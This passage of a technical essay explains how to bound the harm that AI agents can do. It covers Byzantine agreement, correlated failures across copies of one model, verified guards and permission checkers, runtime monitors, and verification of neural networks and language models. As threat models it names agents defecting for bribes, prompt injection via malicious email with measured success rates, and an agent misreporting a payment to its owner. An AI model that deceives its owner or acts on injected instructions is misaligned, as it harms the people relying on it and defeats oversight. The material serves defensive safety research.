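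Lamport, Shostak and Pease published this argument in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), with generals in place of vehicles. It extends to any group with $n \le 3f$. Divide the agents into three teams of at most $f$ members, any one of which could consist entirely of Byzantine agents. If the whole group could reach agreement, then three participants could do so as well, by each simulating one team. Since three can't, agreement requires

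$$n \ge 3f + 1$$

Four participants are enough to tolerate one Byzantine agent. With a third vehicle, D, each vehicle can go by the majority of three reports: what it heard from the controller and what each of the other two vehicles says it heard. If one vehicle lies, an honest vehicle still has two correct reports. If the controller lies, all three vehicles are honest, so they compare the same three reports and reach the same conclusion.

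If the controller digitally signs its instructions, C can't forge one, and two contradictory signed instructions prove that the controller lied. Honest agents can then agree no matter how many others are Byzantine, provided messages arrive within a known time. Without that limit on delays, agreement requires $3f + 1$ agents even with signatures, because an agent that sends nothing looks the same as one whose message is late.

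These results ensure that honest agents reach the same decision, but that decision can be a bad one. Agreement also doesn't physically restrain a Byzantine vehicle. B and C might agree that it's C's turn, and B could still drive onto the bridge.

#### Mixing assumptions

With ten agents, $f$ can be at most 3. This limit is a problem if the agents belong to different owners, since far more than three may cheat when they benefit from it. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) addresses this by modeling each agent as Byzantine, altruistic or rational. Altruistic agents follow the rules even when doing so leaves them worse off, and rational agents follow them unless they can gain by deviating.

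A proof in this model must show that the rules work despite $f$ Byzantine agents and that no rational agent can do better by breaking them. Suppose one of the ten agents has been hijacked and six more would cheat for profit. Counting all seven as Byzantine puts the group far beyond its limit. But if the rules make cheating unprofitable, only the hijacked agent counts towards $f$. Aiyer and colleagues used this principle to build a shared backup service that tolerates any number of rational users.

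The combination is weaker than it looks if someone can change the incentives. One buyer who offers every rational agent a large enough bribe makes six well-behaved agents defect at once.

#### Copies of one model

The limit on $f$ is reassuring if agents fail independently. Suppose each of ten agents has a 1% chance of defecting during some operation. If they defect independently, the probability that four or more defect is about 1 in 500,000. If the ten agents are copies of one AI model and all defect under the same conditions, the probability is 1 in 100, or 5,000 times as high.

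Adding copies doesn't reduce the risk if they all defect together. A hundred agents could tolerate 33 defectors, but the chance of exceeding that limit would still be 1 in 100. Even a small shared risk outweighs the independent risk. If a tenth of each agent's 1% risk comes from a cause that affects all of them, the ten agents have at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding their limit.

Real copies fall between these extremes. They may receive different inputs, and language models usually generate text partly at random. But an attacker can send all of them the same malicious email. If the attack had an independent 81% chance of succeeding against each of ten copies, the rate that CAISI measured for its strongest attack, the attacker would capture more than three of them in over 99.9% of attempts. The failures don't need to be correlated for this to happen, because the shared weakness makes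 each copy likely to fail.

Using different models should reduce the shared risk, though perhaps less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when their companies and designs differed.

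The study is a reason not to treat models from different suppliers as independent without evidence. However, it measured wrong answers to test questions rather than defections, and models that share misconceptions about chemistry may not share a tendency to take bribes. Agents can also influence each other while they run, as in the shared fishing experiment, so even a group of different models could exceed its limit as one agent after another defects.

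When every copy of a model may defect at once, it makes more sense to count models than copies. A group of twelve agents can tolerate at most three defectors. If the group uses three models, with four copies of each, a fault in any one model can defeat it. If it uses four models, with three copies of each, it can survive the loss of one. Tolerating one bad model therefore takes at least four models, and they must be different enough that the same cause won't make two of them defect.

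## Guarantees that hold whatever the agent does

This design puts a barrier at each end of the bridge, and the verified lock controller operates both. A vehicle can now only request entry. If the lock is free, the controller assigns it to that vehicle and raises the barrier; otherwise the barrier stays down. The controller frees the lock only after a sensor detects that the vehicle has left. The proof therefore relies on the sensor instead of assuming, as it did under the original rules, that a vehicle releases the lock itself only on leaving.

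The invariant is that any vehicle on the bridge holds the lock. B may request entry once, a thousand times a second, or while A is crossing. A request has no effect while another vehicle holds the lock, and when the lock is free the bridge is empty. The invariant therefore holds for every possible sequence of requests, including any prompted by a bribe of 150, and the proof needs no assumptions about B's rules, goals or incentives.

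In the previous section, an agent that relied on nobody had to give up the best outcome. The barrier avoids this by limiting what B can do. The proof now assumes that the barrier is the only way onto the bridge, that no vehicle can break through it, and that the sensor works. Engineers can inspect a barrier and a sensor more easily than they can inspect B's intentions.

As before, the guarantee covers safety only, so B can still delay A by parking on the bridge.

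### Proofs about an unconstrained agent

The general method is to assume that the agent can choose any available action at any time, and to prove that the software carrying out its actions permits only allowed effects. In verification tools, the term for such an unconstrained choice is "havoc". In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the programmer declares a procedure that returns an action, without writing its body. Because no code specifies how the procedure chooses, the proof has to work for every action it could return. The proofs about the seL4 kernel treat the programs running on it in much the same way.

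*Containment Verification*, by Royce Moon and Lav Varshney, applies the method to AI agents by verifying the agentic framework, the software that turns a language model's output into actions such as reading a file or calling a tool.

#### The theorem

The notation $s \xrightarrow{a/e} s'$ means a step in which the framework is in state $s$, the agent chooses action $a$, the framework produces the outside effect $e$, and the new state is $s'$. If the framework refuses the action, $e$ is an event that changes nothing. A policy $\Pi(s,a,e,s')$ is true of exactly the permitted steps.

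The proof uses two systems of this kind. $M$ is a simple model, and $I$ is a detailed description of the framework. The agent can choose from the same actions in both. $I$ has to refine $M$, as the seL4 code refines its specification, but the proof now matches effects as well as states. With $R$ relating the states and $Q$ the effects, the conditions are:

- **R1.** The starting states match.
- **R2.** Every step of $I$ has a counterpart in $M$, now with the same action and a matching effect:

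$$R(s_M,s_I) \wedge s_I \xrightarrow{a/e_I} s_I' \;\Rightarrow\; \exists s_M', e_M : \; s_M \xrightarrow{a/e_M} s_M' \wedge R(s_M',s_I') \wedge Q(e_M,e_I)$$

- **R3.** If the step of $M$ satisfies the policy for $M$, the matching step of $I$ satisfies the policy for $I$.

By the soundness theorem, if $M$ satisfies its policy for every sequence of actions and $I$ refines $M$, then $I$ satisfies its policy no matter which agent chooses the actions.

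To see why, take any agent. Together with $I$, it produces a run with actions $a_0, a_1, a_2, \ldots$. By R1, $M$ can start in a matching state, and by R2, it can match each step of the run using the same action. This gives a run of $M$ with the actions that the agent chose. $M$ is safe for every sequence of actions, so this run is safe, and by R3 the original run of $I$ is safe too.

This argument represents the agent only as a list of actions, so it holds regardless of the agent's intelligence, training or goals, and even if an attacker takes control of the agent. If the agent chooses partly at random, the argument applies to each possible outcome of those choices.

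#### The PocketFlow case

Moon and Varshney tried the method on PocketFlow, an open-source framework of about 100 lines. Their version gives the agent four kinds of action. The policy lets the agent read files only inside one folder, call only tools on a list, and take at most a fixed number of steps.

A pipeline of language models wrote the specification, the detailed model and the proof. In four runs on two example agents, Dafny accepted every proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the framework. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens. Dafny then compiled the verified code into Python. When the researchers gave the program a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted effects.

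The second agent searched documents and was supposed to read only those on an approved list, but the specification template had a place for tool calls and none for document reads. When the language model writing the specification could see the source code, it left the record of tool calls empty. The rule "every recorded tool call is on the list" was then true because there were no recorded calls. The proof passed all the automated quality checks while leaving the document reads unprotected. Without access to the code, the language model recorded document reads as tool calls, so the rule applied to them. Moon and Varshney want a further check that each rule has something to apply to.

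The case shows that the method works on a very small piece of real software. It doesn't show how the effort grows for frameworks with dozens of kinds of action, which Moon and Varshney name as the next test.

#### What the guarantee rests on

The trusted base consists of the parts that must be right for the proof to apply but that nobody has proved. For PocketFlow, these are:

- the policy itself;
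- the relations that match states and effects between the two systems;
- the code that turns the language model's text into one of the four kinds of action;
- Dafny's verifier and compiler;
- effect exclusivity, the condition that every outside effect available to the agent passes through the checked interface.

The language model isn't on the list. Effect exclusivity corresponds to the barrier being the only way onto the bridge, and it fails if the agent has any other connection to the outside world. The theorem also doesn't cover faults in the underlying operating system and hardware, so Moon and Varshney recommend adding conventional isolation around the framework.

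They argue that the guarantee doesn't weaken as models become more capable, because its conditions concern ordinary software. This is true of the theorem but less clearly true of the deployed system, since a more capable agent may be more likely to come across an effect that the engineers overlooked.

### A payment agent with a spending limit

Suppose an agent may spend up to $L$ = \$10,000 a day. A small checked program sits between the agent and the bank and keeps a running total $x$, which starts the day at zero. The agent can ask to pay any amount $m$ to anyone. If $m > 0$ and $x + m \le L$, the program adds $m$ to $x$ and then sends the payment. Otherwise it refuses.

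Let $y$ be the money that has actually left the account that day. The invariant is

$$y \le x \le L$$

The invariant holds at the start, when $x$ and $y$ are both zero, and a refusal changes neither. When the program accepts a request, the check keeps $x$ within the limit, and $y$ then rises by at most the $m$ already added to $x$. The proof therefore covers every sequence of requests. It assumes that the bank carries out each instruction at most once and that the agent has no other way to move money.

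The order of the two operations matters because the bank's reply may get lost. If the program added $m$ only after the bank replied, $y$ could exceed $x$. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) uses the same order in a permission checker for AI agents. The checker records each action before carrying it out and keeps counting actions with unknown outcomes against the agent's quota.

| Agent's request | Total before | Decision | Total after |
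|---|---|---|---|
| \$6,000 to a supplier | \$0 | pay | \$6,000 |
| \$5,000 to a supplier | \$6,000 | refuse | \$6,000 |
| \$3,000 to a supplier (bank's reply lost) | \$6,000 | pay | \$9,000 |
| \$3,000 to the same supplier again | \$9,000 | refuse | \$9,000 |
| \$1,000 to a stranger | \$9,000 | pay | \$10,000 |

The proof excludes any payment that would take the day's total over \$10,000. It allows the payment to the stranger, because the rule doesn't limit who gets the money. A list of approved payees would exclude strangers, but the agent could still pay the wrong supplier on the list.

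The agent can also falsely tell its owner that the last \$1,000 went to a supplier, and no rule about payments prevents this. Moon and Varshney restrict their method to properties of actions, their arguments and effects, and the state of the system. The method therefore cannot check whether a sentence is true, because that depends on what the sentence means.

A false statement can also lead to a bad payment if the finance officer approves payments based on the agent's description. Sankar and colleagues reduce this risk by tying each approval to one exact action, including its arguments and the details shown to the approver. Each approval can be used only once. Their proof doesn't cover the step that turns an ordinary conversation into a record of consent.

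In the earlier formula for a proof's value, the spending limit lowers the cost of a defection, $C$, and leaves its probability unchanged. If the account holds \$1 million and the company needs five days to notice that an attacker has taken over the agent, the loss is at most \$50,000. The company can survive that loss and learn from it, even if the takeover was certain.

### Verified permission policies

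A company with dozens of tools and hundreds of rules needs a more general way to write limits like this one. Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed Cedar, a language for rules that permit or forbid an action under stated conditions. One example rule from AWS permits an agent to process refunds under \$500. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a service that checks an agent's tool calls against such rules at a gateway outside the agent's code. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* advises customers to treat the language model as an untrusted actor, which in practice amounts to modelling it as unconstrained.

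#### Does the checker apply the rules correctly?

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of Cedar, a language for writing access rules, built in the proof assistant Lean. The team proved that Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and that a rule forbidding a request overrides every rule permitting it. The proofs cover the 1,673-line model but not the 15,693 lines of Rust that customers use. The team tested the Rust code by comparing it with the model on millions of random inputs. Work on the proofs exposed 4 bugs, and testing exposed another 21. The evidence that the deployed code follows the model is therefore extensive but statistical, and random tests can miss an input that a deliberate attacker could find.

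#### Do the rules permit what their author intended?

AWS gives an example of an agent that applies bulk discounts, except on limited-edition products. An administrator adds a condition so that the exception applies only to orders of more than 200 items. This narrows the exception, so an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though adding a condition seems to tighten the policy. Cedar's analysis tool compares the two versions of the policy over all possible requests and reports that the new one is more permissive.

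The tool translates the rules into a logical formula and passes it to a solver, a program that searches for a request satisfying the formula. In *SymCert*, Torlak (2026) proved five such analyses correct in one work day, using components she had already verified. The proofs assume that the solver is correct. The analyses found possible mistakes in three of eight example applications.

#### Rules that depend on history

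Standard Cedar rules don't consider earlier requests, so a cap of \$500 on each refund doesn't limit the total. A newer kind of rule does consider them. An example in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* blocks any transfer that would bring the five-minute total to 3,000 or more. AWS notes that the total covers only one session and warns against relying on session limits when the caller controls the session's identifier. Such a rule therefore reliably limits spending only if something outside the agent controls the sessions.

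Sankar and colleagues wrote a checker in Lean for rules of this kind, such as "the customer has confirmed this exchange, and nothing has used up the confirmation since". They proved that, for every policy and every history, it allows an action exactly when:

- at least one rule permits the action;
- the action meets every applicable requirement;
- no rule forbids it;
- the checker can evaluate all the relevant conditions without error.

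The last condition means that the checker refuses an action when information is missing. The guarantee also assumes that every consequential action goes through the checker and that the checker gets accurate information about the outside system.

The checker was tested with five small language models on simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. Without it, the agents carried out at least 33 actions that the policy forbids, and with it they carried out none. The theorem guarantees that there will be none if its assumptions hold, so the experiment is mainly evidence that they held in this setting. The agents could still do their work with the checker, completing 70.9% of tasks when each refusal came with an explanation, compared with 72.7% without the checker. This difference is small enough to be due to chance.

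The theorem covers every policy, so adding a tool means writing more rules but no new proof. The customer-service policies took 583 lines for 43 tools. For PocketFlow, Moon and Varshney verified the loop that carries out the actions, so a wider interface adds cases to the proof. The more general theorem, however, leaves more of the surrounding software in the trusted base.

### Guards that take control

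Unlike a guard on payments, which can block a transfer and leave the money where it is, a guard on a moving machine needs a safe action to substitute for the blocked command, because a car keeps moving when a steering command is refused. The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) divides into a high-performance controller that has not been proved safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one controls the machine.

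The monitor has to switch to the safe controller before the machine is in danger, because recovery may be impossible after that. In the car-following example, suppose a learned driving system controls the rear car and a monitor checks the gap every half second. With both cars at 30 m/s and the brakes assumed earlier, the rear car needs a gap of about 83 metres. Above that, the learned system may do anything within the car's limits for the next half second, including accelerating as hard as it can, because braking afterwards will still prevent a collision. Below 83 metres, the monitor hands control to a program that only brakes. The proof covers this lane and these physical limits, and requires no assumption about the learned system.

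A better safe controller gives the learned controller more freedom. If the program could brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the required gap would shrink from 83 metres to about 42. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) notes that the region where engineers have certified the safe controller limits how permissive the monitor can be. The paper proposes switching among several safe controllers as conditions change.

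#### Guards that can make mistakes

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) works out when a guard's guarantee holds for every possible controller. The controller must be connected to the motors and brakes only through the guard, and the safe controller needs its own certificate. A further condition applies to guards with a known error rate. Suppose a guard wrongly permits any given unsafe action 5% of the time, with independent errors. If a planner proposes ten unsafe actions in turn, the chance that the guard permits at least one is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. This can happen even if the planner isn't hostile, since many planners try again after a refusal.

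The error rate therefore has to apply to the guard's whole set of permitted actions. Let $\alpha_t$ be an upper bound on the chance that the set contains any unsafe action at step $t$, and let $\eta$ bound the chance that the safe controller's certificate fails. Wan and colleagues prove that, for any controller,

$$P(\text{violation within } T \text{ steps}) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t + \eta$$

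To keep the sum below 1 in 1,000 over 1,000 decisions, the guard's error rate must average less than one in a million per decision. For the payment limit, $\alpha_t$ is zero because the program compares exact numbers from its own records. The car's monitor has to estimate the gap from sensors, so nearly all of its statistical risk comes from that estimate.

Poor sensors also force a choice between safety and usefulness. Suppose a camera has to tell the bridge controller whether the bridge is empty. Let $\alpha$ be the chance of opening the barrier when the bridge is occupied, $\beta$ the chance of keeping it closed when the bridge is empty, and $\delta$ a measure of how different the two situations look to the camera, from 0 for identical to 1 for always distinguishable. A second theorem by Wan and colleagues implies that

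$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1$$

In fog so thick that an empty bridge and an occupied one look the same, $\delta$ is 0, and a controller that opens 99% of the time when the bridge is empty also opens at least 99% of the time when it is occupied. Even if $\delta$ is 0.95, the same controller opens at least 4% of the time when the bridge is occupied. Lowering these minimum rates requires a better sensor, because no proof about the controller's software can change them.

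#### Learned perception

A self-driving car's guard has to find other vehicles in camera images, which usually requires machine learning. The guard then depends on a machine-learned component, even though it was meant to remove the need to trust such components. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, regard this as a central difficulty for driverless cars and many other systems. They recommend layering several dissimilar guards, with conventionally engineered ones at the bottom, and splitting the operating conditions into small, well-defined domains. Dissimilar guards help less if their errors coincide, as language models' errors often do.

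Another approach is to assume a limit on how wrong the perception can be and prove safety within that limit. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, tried this in simulation on 45 cruise-control scenarios where the original system had violated its safety requirement. Their correction takes all the situations consistent with the perception system's output and acts on the most dangerous one. It kept the car safe in 33 scenarios, and the drive took 2.8% longer on average. Miao et al. attribute the other 12 failures to perception errors outside the limit they had estimated from data.

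*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) instead attaches a probability to the limit. Its guard for an aircraft on a taxiway computes a set of positions that contains the true one with a chosen probability, and permits only actions that are safe for every position in the set. At 99%, about one set in a hundred will miss the true position. A higher probability requires larger sets, so the guard refuses more actions. The probability is valid only if the images resemble those used to calibrate the guard, and ordinary testing is limited by the same condition.

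A guard for a software agent can often avoid perception, because the facts it needs are in a database. It can look up who owns an order or how much the agent has spent. But if a rule forbids sending confidential information, a person or a program has to recognise that information, and using a learned classifier to do so brings back the problem of perception.

### Narrow and wide interfaces

The actions an agent can request determine how much a proof can exclude. The payment agent could have any of these interfaces:

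| What the agent can request | What a proof can exclude | Useful work it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Payment of a particular approved invoice | Payments without an approved invoice | Deposits and refunds |
| Any amount to a payee on a list, up to a daily limit | Totals over the limit, payees not on the list | Paying a new supplier |
| Any amount to anyone, up to a daily limit | Totals over the limit | Large urgent payments |
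| Any command on a computer with full access to the account | Nothing about payments | Almost none |

Moon and Varshney likewise argue that when a tool runs arbitrary commands, the guarantee can be no stronger than whatever limits those commands. A narrow interface, by contrast, gives the agent no way to express a forbidden action.

In tests with deliberate attacks, Sankar and colleagues gave agents a narrow interface that let them read the customer's own records and public data but change nothing. The success rate of attacks in the user's own instructions fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the agents also completed only 12.5% of legitimate tasks, down from 53.1%, because many of the tasks required changes. In the telephone-company tasks, which rarely required changes, attack success fell from 55.1% to 2.4% while legitimate success stayed at about 75%.

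Some of the remaining attacks needed no forbidden action because the harm was in the agent's reply. In the customer-service and travel tests, attacks of this kind succeeded 30.2% of the time with the guard, compared with 41.0% without it. Narrowing the set of tools further would do little to stop them.

Rules can also be too strict for the work. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, had language models translate an 88-rule policy for medical-records agents into Cedar. Applied to recordings of agents doing ordinary tasks, the translated policy blocked between 94% and 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record. They present this as evidence of broad coverage, but they did not measure usefulness. Many of the blocks came from rules that require the agent to restate the patient's details and get confirmation first, and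 an agent that knew the rules might have done so. Still, a policy that blocks almost every change to a medical record would be hard to use, and Mondl and colleagues warn that developers respond to such policies by switching the protection off altogether.

A guard can recover some usefulness by explaining its refusals. When the checker built by Sankar and colleagues named the broken rule and gave a hint, agents met the missing requirement and completed 9.1% of the refused actions, compared with 5.5% after a bare refusal. The team also built a search for a permitted alternative close to the original request. If an agent has spent 60 of a budget of 100 and requests 70 more, the search can propose 40, with a proof that the policy allows it. The search found an alternative for 88 of 252 recorded refusals caused by a wrong value, such as the amount or payment method, typically in two milliseconds.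 The agents never received these suggestions, so their effect on real work is unknown.

The interface can be narrower for some actions than for others. The payment agent could search invoices and draft emails freely, while the interface enforces the spending limit on payments and requires approval for large ones. Sending the emails needs its own rules if the agent has read anything confidential, since a disclosure can be as hard to reverse as a payment.

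## What can be proved about the agent that makes the decisions

A guard limits what an agent can do, but within those limits the agent can still pay the wrong supplier or mislead its owner. Ruling that out would take a proof about the agent's own decisions. Whether anyone can produce such a proof depends mostly on how developers built the agent.

### Agents with written beliefs and goals

Some autonomous systems make decisions with a program that people wrote in terms of beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is a stored statement, such as "the gap ahead is safe". A goal is something the agent tries to bring about, and a plan specifies what the agent does when something happens while it holds certain beliefs. A cruise-control agent might have the goal of driving at the speed limit, a plan to accelerate if it believes the gap is safe, and a plan to brake when it stops believing this.

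*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) uses model checking to verify the agent's program. In most of the paper's systems, separate software turns sensor readings into beliefs, and its code shows every belief it could supply. Whenever the agent acts, the model checker tries every combination of the beliefs chosen for the check that might come next. Some combinations make little physical sense, such as a driver braking and accelerating at once. The result holds for any sequence of the chosen beliefs, whether or not they are true.

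Write $\Box$ for "at every moment of every run" and $\mathrm{Bel}$ for "the agent believes that". An ordinary safety requirement has the form $\Box\,\neg\text{bad}$, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues replace it with

$$\Box\,\mathrm{Bel}\,\neg\text{bad}$$

The formula $\Box\,\mathrm{Bel}\,\neg\text{bad}$ requires the agent to believe, at every moment, that nothing bad is happening. The wording given for it, "the agent never believes that something bad happens", expresses a weaker condition, $\Box\,\neg\mathrm{Bel}\,\text{bad}$. An agent with no belief about whether the bridge is occupied satisfies the weaker condition but not the stronger one.

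The same choice arises for actions. "The agent never does what it believes to be unsafe" would be $\Box(\mathrm{Does}\,a \Rightarrow \neg\mathrm{Bel}\,\text{unsafe}(a))$, which lets an ignorant agent do anything. For cruise control, the team proved a stricter requirement:

$$\Box(\mathrm{Does}\,\text{accelerate} \Rightarrow \mathrm{Bel}\,\text{safe})$$

Here the agent needs a positive belief that the gap is safe before it may accelerate.

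#### The satellite study

In one case study, a satellite has to take its place in a formation. It has three thrusters with two fuel lines each, and the agent can switch lines if one bursts. The team tested the program in simulation, where a "gremlin" agent inserted hardware faults, and on a physical test rig, then model-checked it on a laptop.

| What they proved | Thrusters that may fail | States | Time |
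|---|---|---|---|
| If planning and movement succeed, the agent eventually believes it is holding its place | none | 33 | 10 s |
| The same, if switching fuel lines also works and no fault is beyond repair | one | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| If planning succeeds, the agent eventually believes either that it is holding its place or that a thruster is broken | three | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |

Model checking exposed faults that the tests had missed, all in situations where information changed quickly. For example, news of a broken thruster could arrive after the agent had aborted the manoeuvre, or a repaired thruster could break again. The team wrote extra plans for these cases.

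The second proof covers only one thruster because allowing all three to fail made the check too large to complete in reasonable time. A newer computer would run the check faster but would not eliminate state explosion.

#### Choices and outcomes

These results concern what the agent chooses given its beliefs. Dennis and colleagues illustrate the gap between choices and outcomes with a robot that searches a nine-square grid for a person trapped under rubble. Model checking shows that if the robot never believes it has seen anyone, it eventually believes it has visited every square. To conclude that it finds the person, they had to assume that its sensors and motors work and that the person stays still. If the person crawls from an unsearched square to a searched one, the robot can finish its search without finding anyone, even though every property proved about it still holds.

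With the right assumptions, a proof about choices can become part of a proof about outcomes. For cruise control, the argument would be:

1. The car accelerates only if it believes the gap is safe, as the model checker proved.
2. If it believes the gap is safe, the gap is safe. This is an assumption about the sensors and the software that interprets them.
3. A car that accelerates only when the gap is safe, and otherwise brakes hard enough, never hits the car in front. This is a theorem about motion, like the one for the car-following rule.

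The third step also depends on braking. The agent has a braking plan, but the requirement in step 1 covers only acceleration, so a complete argument needs another check for braking.

For defection, the main advantage of such an agent is that its goals and plans are all written in the program, and none of its goals are learned. Suppose vehicle B is an agent of this kind, and a model checker proves that it enters the bridge only if it believes it holds the lock. A bribe can't change that unless the program contains a plan for accepting bribes, and the check would have exposed any such plan that leads onto the bridge.

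An attacker can still manipulate the agent by giving it false beliefs. If the attacker forges a message that B holds the lock, the agent moves onto an occupied bridge, even though the proof about its choices remains true. Dennis and colleagues explicitly exclude malicious agents that send conflicting messages from their study of several satellites.

### Neural networks

A neural network is a long formula, with no list of beliefs to inspect. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies a simple function to the results, commonly $\mathrm{relu}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the weights, or parameters.

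A network verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a requirement on the outputs, and tries to prove that every input in the set meets the requirement. The most common requirement is local robustness. For a classifier $f$, an input $x_0$ and a small number $\varepsilon$, it is

$$\text{for every } x: \quad \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(x_0)$$

This means that changing each number in the input by at most $\varepsilon$ never changes the answer. If $x_0$ is a photograph of a stop sign that the network classifies correctly, it will still classify the photograph as a stop sign after any such change to the pixels. The definition doesn't require the answer to be correct, so a network that classifies the sign as a balloon can also be robust.

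#### A proof by intervals

The simplest sound method carries a range of possible values through the network. Take a network with two inputs and one output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2 - 0.5), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2$$

Let $x_1$ lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3. Then:

- $x_1 - x_2$ lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and so does $h_1$.
- $x_1 + x_2 - 0.5$ lies between 0 and 0.4, and so does $h_2$.
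- $y$ therefore lies between $0.1 - 0.4 = -0.3$ and $0.5 - 0 = 0.5$.

The true range is narrower. Neither sum goes below zero, so relu changes nothing, and $y = (x_1 - x_2) - (x_1 + x_2 - 0.5) = 0.5 - 2x_2$. This lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so $y > -0.2$ is true, but the interval method can't prove it.

The bound of −0.3 combines the smallest $h_1$ with the largest $h_2$, which can't occur together because the first requires $x_1 = 0.4$ and the second requires $x_1 = 0.6$. When the method replaces $h_1$ and $h_2$ with separate ranges, it loses the information that both depend on $x_1$.

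One remedy is to divide the inputs into smaller sets and prove the claim for each. If each piece of $x_1$'s range has width $w$, the lower bound on $y$ is $-0.1 - w$:

| Pieces | Width of each | Lower bound on $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 0.05 | −0.15 |

Dividing the input range into two pieces is not quite enough to prove the claim, but dividing it into four is. This method works well with two inputs, but a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of each would produce about $10^{925}$ pieces.

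Another remedy is to keep formulas instead of ranges, so that $x_1$ cancels as it did above. When a sum could be either positive or negative, relu does not follow a single straight line, so the verifier bounds it between two straight lines, which loses some precision. If the resulting bounds are too loose, the verifier can check the positive and negative cases separately, but each split can double the number of cases. Most leading tools combine these techniques.

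#### The 2026 competition

Researchers compare these tools every year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 tools and 3,618 problems involving 553 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear formulas and case splitting on graphics processors. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding agent, came second.

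A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The best tool on each set of problems gets a score of 100, regardless of how many it solved. The scores therefore show how tools compare with each other, and a tool with a high score may have left many problems unsolved.

The networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The table gives four examples, with descriptions from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

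| What the network does | Parameters | What the verifier has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates how long an aircraft part will last | 60,000–262,000 | The estimate stays in an expected range for given ranges of sensor readings |
| Predicts good settings for a power grid | 4,000–680,000 | Any violation of the grid's limits stays within a tolerance |
| Classifies small pictures with a vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | The answer is locally robust |
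| Classifies photographs | 138 million | The answer survives changes to one pixel, several or all of them |

The difficulty of verifying a network depends on its size, its type and how much its input may change. A large network is easier to verify when only one pixel may change than when all 150,528 input values may. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, are harder to verify because they contain more complicated functions than relu. The transformer problems therefore use networks with only two or three layers and a simpler substitute for one standard component. Kaulen and colleagues report that these two networks are about 60% accurate on ordinary pictures.

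In one set of problems, the task is to determine whether a drone settles into stable flight when its controller is a neural network with 275 parameters. In the proof, another small neural network stands in for the drone. Researchers trained it to imitate a real drone's motion, so the result depends on how good the imitation is.

Memory is also an obstacle to verifying large networks. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* proposes splitting the work into a sequence of smaller problems connected by assumptions, much as contracts divide a proof about two vehicles.

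#### How much of the input space a proof covers

In the transformer problems, $\varepsilon$ is 1/255, so each of the 3,072 numbers in a picture can take at most three of its 256 possible values. One robustness proof covers at most $(3/256)^{3072}$ of all possible pictures, or about one in $10^{5932}$. Nearly all the others are noise that no camera would produce. That is reassuring if the input comes from a camera, but someone who can send the network a file can send any of these other pictures.

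For text, it isn't clear what counts as a small change. Deleting "not" from "do not pay this invoice" alters one word and reverses the meaning. An attacker who hides instructions in an email can also write an entirely new one, so a proof about slight variations of a harmless email offers little protection.

### Bounds on what a language model writes

Language models have billions of parameters, and nobody can yet verify them the way competition entrants verify small classifiers. Recent methods instead compute bounds on how often a model breaks a rule. *Containment Verification* describes three: BEAVER (2025), C³LLM (2026) and Lumos (2026).

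BEAVER handles prefix-closed rules, meaning that if a text obeys the rule, so does every beginning of that text. Such rules are safety properties. Examples are that the output never contains private personal data, or that the text written so far fits a certain format.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which makes bounds of this kind possible. Suppose the payment agent is answering a particular email and must not reveal the account password. A program follows the most likely replies token by token and adds up their probabilities:

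- 90% of the probability belongs to complete replies without the password;
- 2% belongs to beginnings that already contain it;
- 8% belongs to beginnings that the program has not yet followed to the end.

The chance of a safe reply is therefore between 90% and 98%. Following more of the unfinished replies narrows the range. Unlike an estimate from samples, this range is certain, provided the probabilities are the ones the model uses when it runs.

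C³LLM gives statistical bounds on how often a model fails in whole conversations. Testing conversations can reveal failures that single questions miss, such as a model that refuses a request at first and gives in after several more messages. The bounds are Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard way to infer a range for a failure rate from the number of failures in a sample. If there are no failures in $n$ sampled conversations, the one-sided 95% interval gives approximately the $3/n$ bound from ordinary testing.

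Lumos is a language for precisely describing the distribution of prompts that a statistical certificate covers. One of its uses is checking models that interpret driving scenes.

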